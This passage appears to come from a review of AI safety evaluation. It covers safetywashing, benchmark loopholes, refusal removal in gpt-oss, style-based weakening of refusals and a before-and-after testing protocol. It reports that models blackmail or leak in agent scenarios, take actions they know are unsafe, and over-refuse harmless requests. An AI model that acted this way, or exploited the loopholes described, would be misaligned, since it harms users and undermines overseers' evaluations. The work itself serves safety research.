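| TruthfulQA | avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | gives answers people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | treats groups equally in decisions | 33% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | resists them | −31% |
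| MACHIAVELLI | avoids seeking power in text games | −46% |
| Sycophancy | doesn't echo the user's opinion | −67% |
| WMDP, biology | lacks hazardous knowledge | −88% |

For comparison, pairs of capability tests correlate at 67.5% on average. Around half of the safety tests correlated closely with capability, so a developer could present a larger model as a safer one. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing. They tentatively suggest that tests of moral knowledge correlate with capability, while tests of a model's tendencies often don't. A model can do very well on ETHICS, for example, by knowing what people consider wrong.

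These correlations come from comparing different models and don't carry over to two versions of the same model, so a test that is useless for ranking models on safety may still detect what an edit did. TruthfulQA scores track capability closely across models, but they fell in all 13 models that lost their refusals, while MMLU scores stayed nearly level. Ren and colleagues make the same distinction for the Brier score, which mixes calibration with accuracy. It correlates with accuracy at 95.5% across chat models, so it is a poor guide to which model is better calibrated, but it can still be useful for comparing calibration methods on one model.

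Two studies from 2026 extend this work. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 of these for the main analysis. Scores on several kinds of safety test again correlated more closely with capability than with each other. In one question from BBQ, a bias test, Maria and John go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong, although the text doesn't specify. A biased model may answer John, but so may a model that reasons badly. BBQ accuracy correlated better with reasoning tests than with other bias tests.

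Refusal was an exception. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, and one underlying trait could not account for both results. A model that declines everything would therefore score well if refusal were the only measure. Results from different refusal benchmarks also agreed only weakly, so a single benchmark is weak evidence that refusal survived.

Wang and colleagues found a similar loophole in R-Judge, where a model reads records of an agent's actions and labels them safe or unsafe. Its headline score is F1, which combines precision (the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct) and recall (the share of unsafe records the model catches). If a share π of the records is unsafe, a model that always answers "unsafe" has precision π and recall 1, so

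F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

In R-Judge, the proportion of unsafe records (π) is 0.527, so a model that labels every record unsafe gets an F1 score of 0.690. That is higher than the scores of five of the 21 real models, all of which could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some degree. An edit that made a model label everything unsafe could look like an improvement.

### Knowledge and honesty in TruthfulQA

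A TruthfulQA score mixes knowledge with honesty, because a model can fail either through ignorance or by repeating a myth it knows to be false. A truthful statement matches the world, while an honest one only has to match what the speaker believes.

A simple model of the score separates knowledge from honesty. Let k be the share of questions where the model knows the truth, h the chance that it gives the true answer when it knows it, and g the chance that it picks the true answer when it doesn't:

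score = k·h + (1 − k)·g

With k = 0.8, h = 0.7 and g = 0.2, the model scores 60%. If an edit lowers the model's honesty, h, to 0.65 but leaves its knowledge alone, the score falls to 56%. The score also falls to 56% if the edit instead erases facts and lowers k to 0.72. A drop in the benchmark score therefore doesn't show whether the model has become less honest or more ignorant.

To distinguish lost knowledge from changed conduct, an evaluator can ask for the same fact in a plain question that doesn't mention the myth. If the edited model answers correctly but still accepts the myth when the user brings it up, the change is in conduct. This test would be useful for models that score lower on TruthfulQA after refusal removal, since they may not have forgotten any facts.

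### Wording, format and broken answers

Style can also distort a safety score. Many requests in safety benchmarks combine a harmful topic with an instruction about form, such as a request for a list. *When Style Breaks Safety* (Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) tested 36 models on 2,134 requests from seven benchmarks, once as written and once with only the harmful topic left. Of these models, 32 gave harmful answers more often with the original wording. Neither a model's size nor its release date predicted the difference.

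Part of this effect may come from shortening the requests, because a bare topic is not quite an instruction and a model could respond to it with a harmless definition. However, Xiao and colleagues also saw the effect in a controlled experiment where they added style wording themselves. When they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on harmless requests for lists, it became more likely to comply with harmful requests for lists. They found the same effect with requests for poems.

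Fine-tuning that seems to change only format can also change whether the model refuses requests in that format. A safety test that uses only other formats would miss the damage. Testers can guard against this by running each request in several formats, including the one used in the new training data, and reporting the results for each format separately.

Desai and colleagues found that a benchmark's scoring method was a better predictor than its subject of which other benchmarks it agreed with. One multiple-choice refusal test grouped with other multiple-choice tests rather than with tests where a model writes its own refusal. Choosing the safe reply from a list is closer to answering an exam question than to refusing a request, so a model with its refusals removed might still do well on that test.

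Modified models may also write nonsense, which makes their safety harder to measure. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuned models sometimes respond incoherently to safety prompts and that automated judges are unreliable on such answers. It also found that conclusions about the effect of fine-tuning could change with the choice of benchmark or judge. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, found that safety results varied a surprising amount even after trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up. Testing one fine-tuned copy is therefore not enough to establish how a type of training affects safety.

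### What capability tests are good for

A study of alignment still needs capability tests because they detect collateral damage. The losses that CapTrack reported in mathematics and in other languages would not have shown up in a count of refusals. Capability tests also help prevent a loss of ability from being mistaken for a gain in safety. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so an edit that broke a model's ability to use tools would raise its safety score. The smallest model in Wang and colleagues' main comparison, Llama 3.1 8B, had the best AgentHarm score of all 18 models and the worst record at recognising harmless behaviour in R-Judge.

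Capability benchmarks can also measure what a model could do once its refusals are gone. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues trained the larger one to stop refusing (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). Its refusal rate on unsafe prompts fell to nearly 0%, while its scores on benchmarks such as GPQA stayed about the same. The activation edits produced the same pattern, but this model had been through extensive reinforcement learning.

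The model OpenAI planned to release scored 0.0 on one set of written biology questions because it refused to answer. After training that focused on biology and also removed the refusals, it scored above the human expert baseline on that test. It still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

Wallace and colleagues then compared the retrained models with others. In biology, the retrained model scored one point higher than OpenAI's o3 on one of the company's own tests and lower on the rest. OpenAI had already judged o3 below its "High" risk level. In cybersecurity, further training made little difference, and the original model had never refused those tasks. Every version failed all the simulated network attacks unless it received hints. These results contributed to the decision to release the models.

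The study also found that reducing the biology data used in pretraining had no substantial effect on these tests. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets roughly in half for gpt-oss, but not for o4-mini. After the same anti-refusal training, the two models reached similar biology scores.

A worst-case test can only give a lower limit on what a model could do. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that more data or better tools might have brought out more capability. They also didn't retrain the rival open models in the same way, so their comparison probably understates what those models could do. Still, the method measures the right thing for an open model, because anyone can change the model's behavior after release, and its capabilities then limit how much harm it can do.

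### A before-and-after evaluation

Someone who wants to know what a modification did to a chat model should test the original and the modified version side by side, with the same prompts, template, system prompt and sampling settings. Six areas need separate results:

| Area | What to test | What to check alongside it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | "Who are you?", in the default state and in a role | the same questions without a system prompt |
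| Format | length, layout, stopping at the end of a turn, IFEval | whether the content is still right |
| Refusal | harmful requests, in plain and styled wording | refusals of harmless requests; coherence |
| Honesty | questions with a false premise or a user's wrong opinion | the same facts in a neutral question |
| Conduct in agent tasks | harmful tasks, planted instructions, chances to leak or deceive | success on matching harmless tasks |
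| Knowledge | exam questions, rare facts, mathematics, other languages | changed answers; probabilities as well as written answers |

The right-hand column matters as much as the middle one because a fall in harmful answers means little if the model has also stopped giving coherent answers. Similarly, a wrong answer to a loaded question means something different when the model answers the neutral version correctly.

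*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) is a good template for the procedure. It compares models on the same questions, but first runs a null test on two samples from one model. Any difference between those samples is noise, so the test should not report a change. A positive control checks that the test can detect a real change. For refusal, the evaluator could include a copy of the model with the refusal direction suppressed. If the test misses that change, its result on a subtler edit is unreliable.

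The evaluator should also decide beforehand how small a difference counts as none. Failing to find a significant change is much weaker evidence than showing that any change is small. For example, on a test with 50 harmful requests, an edited model might lose three refusals and gain one. The change is −4 points, with a 95% interval of roughly −12 to +4. This isn't significant, but the interval includes a loss of more than a tenth of all refusals.

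If the model loses five refusals and gains three across 400 requests, its refusal rate falls by 0.5 points, with a standard error of 0.7. To claim equivalence, researchers usually check whether the 90% interval lies inside the bounds they set. Here the interval runs from about −1.7 to +0.7, so the evaluator could fairly say that refusal stayed within 3 points of its original rate on requests of this kind. A model tends to treat different wordings of the same request alike, so the statistics should count each group of wordings as one unit.

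If the modification involves training, the evaluator should repeat it with different random seeds and test every resulting model. Otherwise an apparent difference between two methods may only be chance variation between runs.

### Conduct beyond style and refusal

Alignment covers more than style and refusal. A model can be courteous, call itself an AI assistant and decline every request for help making a weapon, yet still deceive its user or misuse the access it has as an agent. A refusal test given after an edit does not show whether the model will do either.

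Wang and colleagues' results suggest how well one kind of safety predicts another. After they adjusted for knowledge, a model's AgentHarm score correlated at +0.72 with its resistance to jailbreaks, as one would expect, since both tests measure whether a model complies with harmful requests. The score's correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks was only +0.13. With 19 models, that figure is too uncertain to rule out a real connection, but it gives no reason to use one test in place of the other. Models differed widely in how often they blackmailed or leaked in these scenarios. Mistral Large did so in 85% of its decisions and o3-mini in 1%.

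A model's answers about what it should do are not enough to show how it will act. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a review of 40 benchmarks, notes that agents in several of them recognised an action as unsafe and took it anyway. An exam in ethics or security would not reveal this gap between knowledge and conduct, which is similar to the one in TruthfulQA.

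Detecting rare failures takes far more test runs than most evaluations include. If each run has a chance p of serious misconduct, the chance of seeing none in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on p of about 3/n. After 300 runs without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, or 10,000 failures in a million uses. The calculation holds only if the test runs resemble actual use. Of the 40 benchmarks in the review, 34 run in a sandbox. Twenty-four measure only safety, so a low rate of harm on those may come from an agent that was unable to finish the task.
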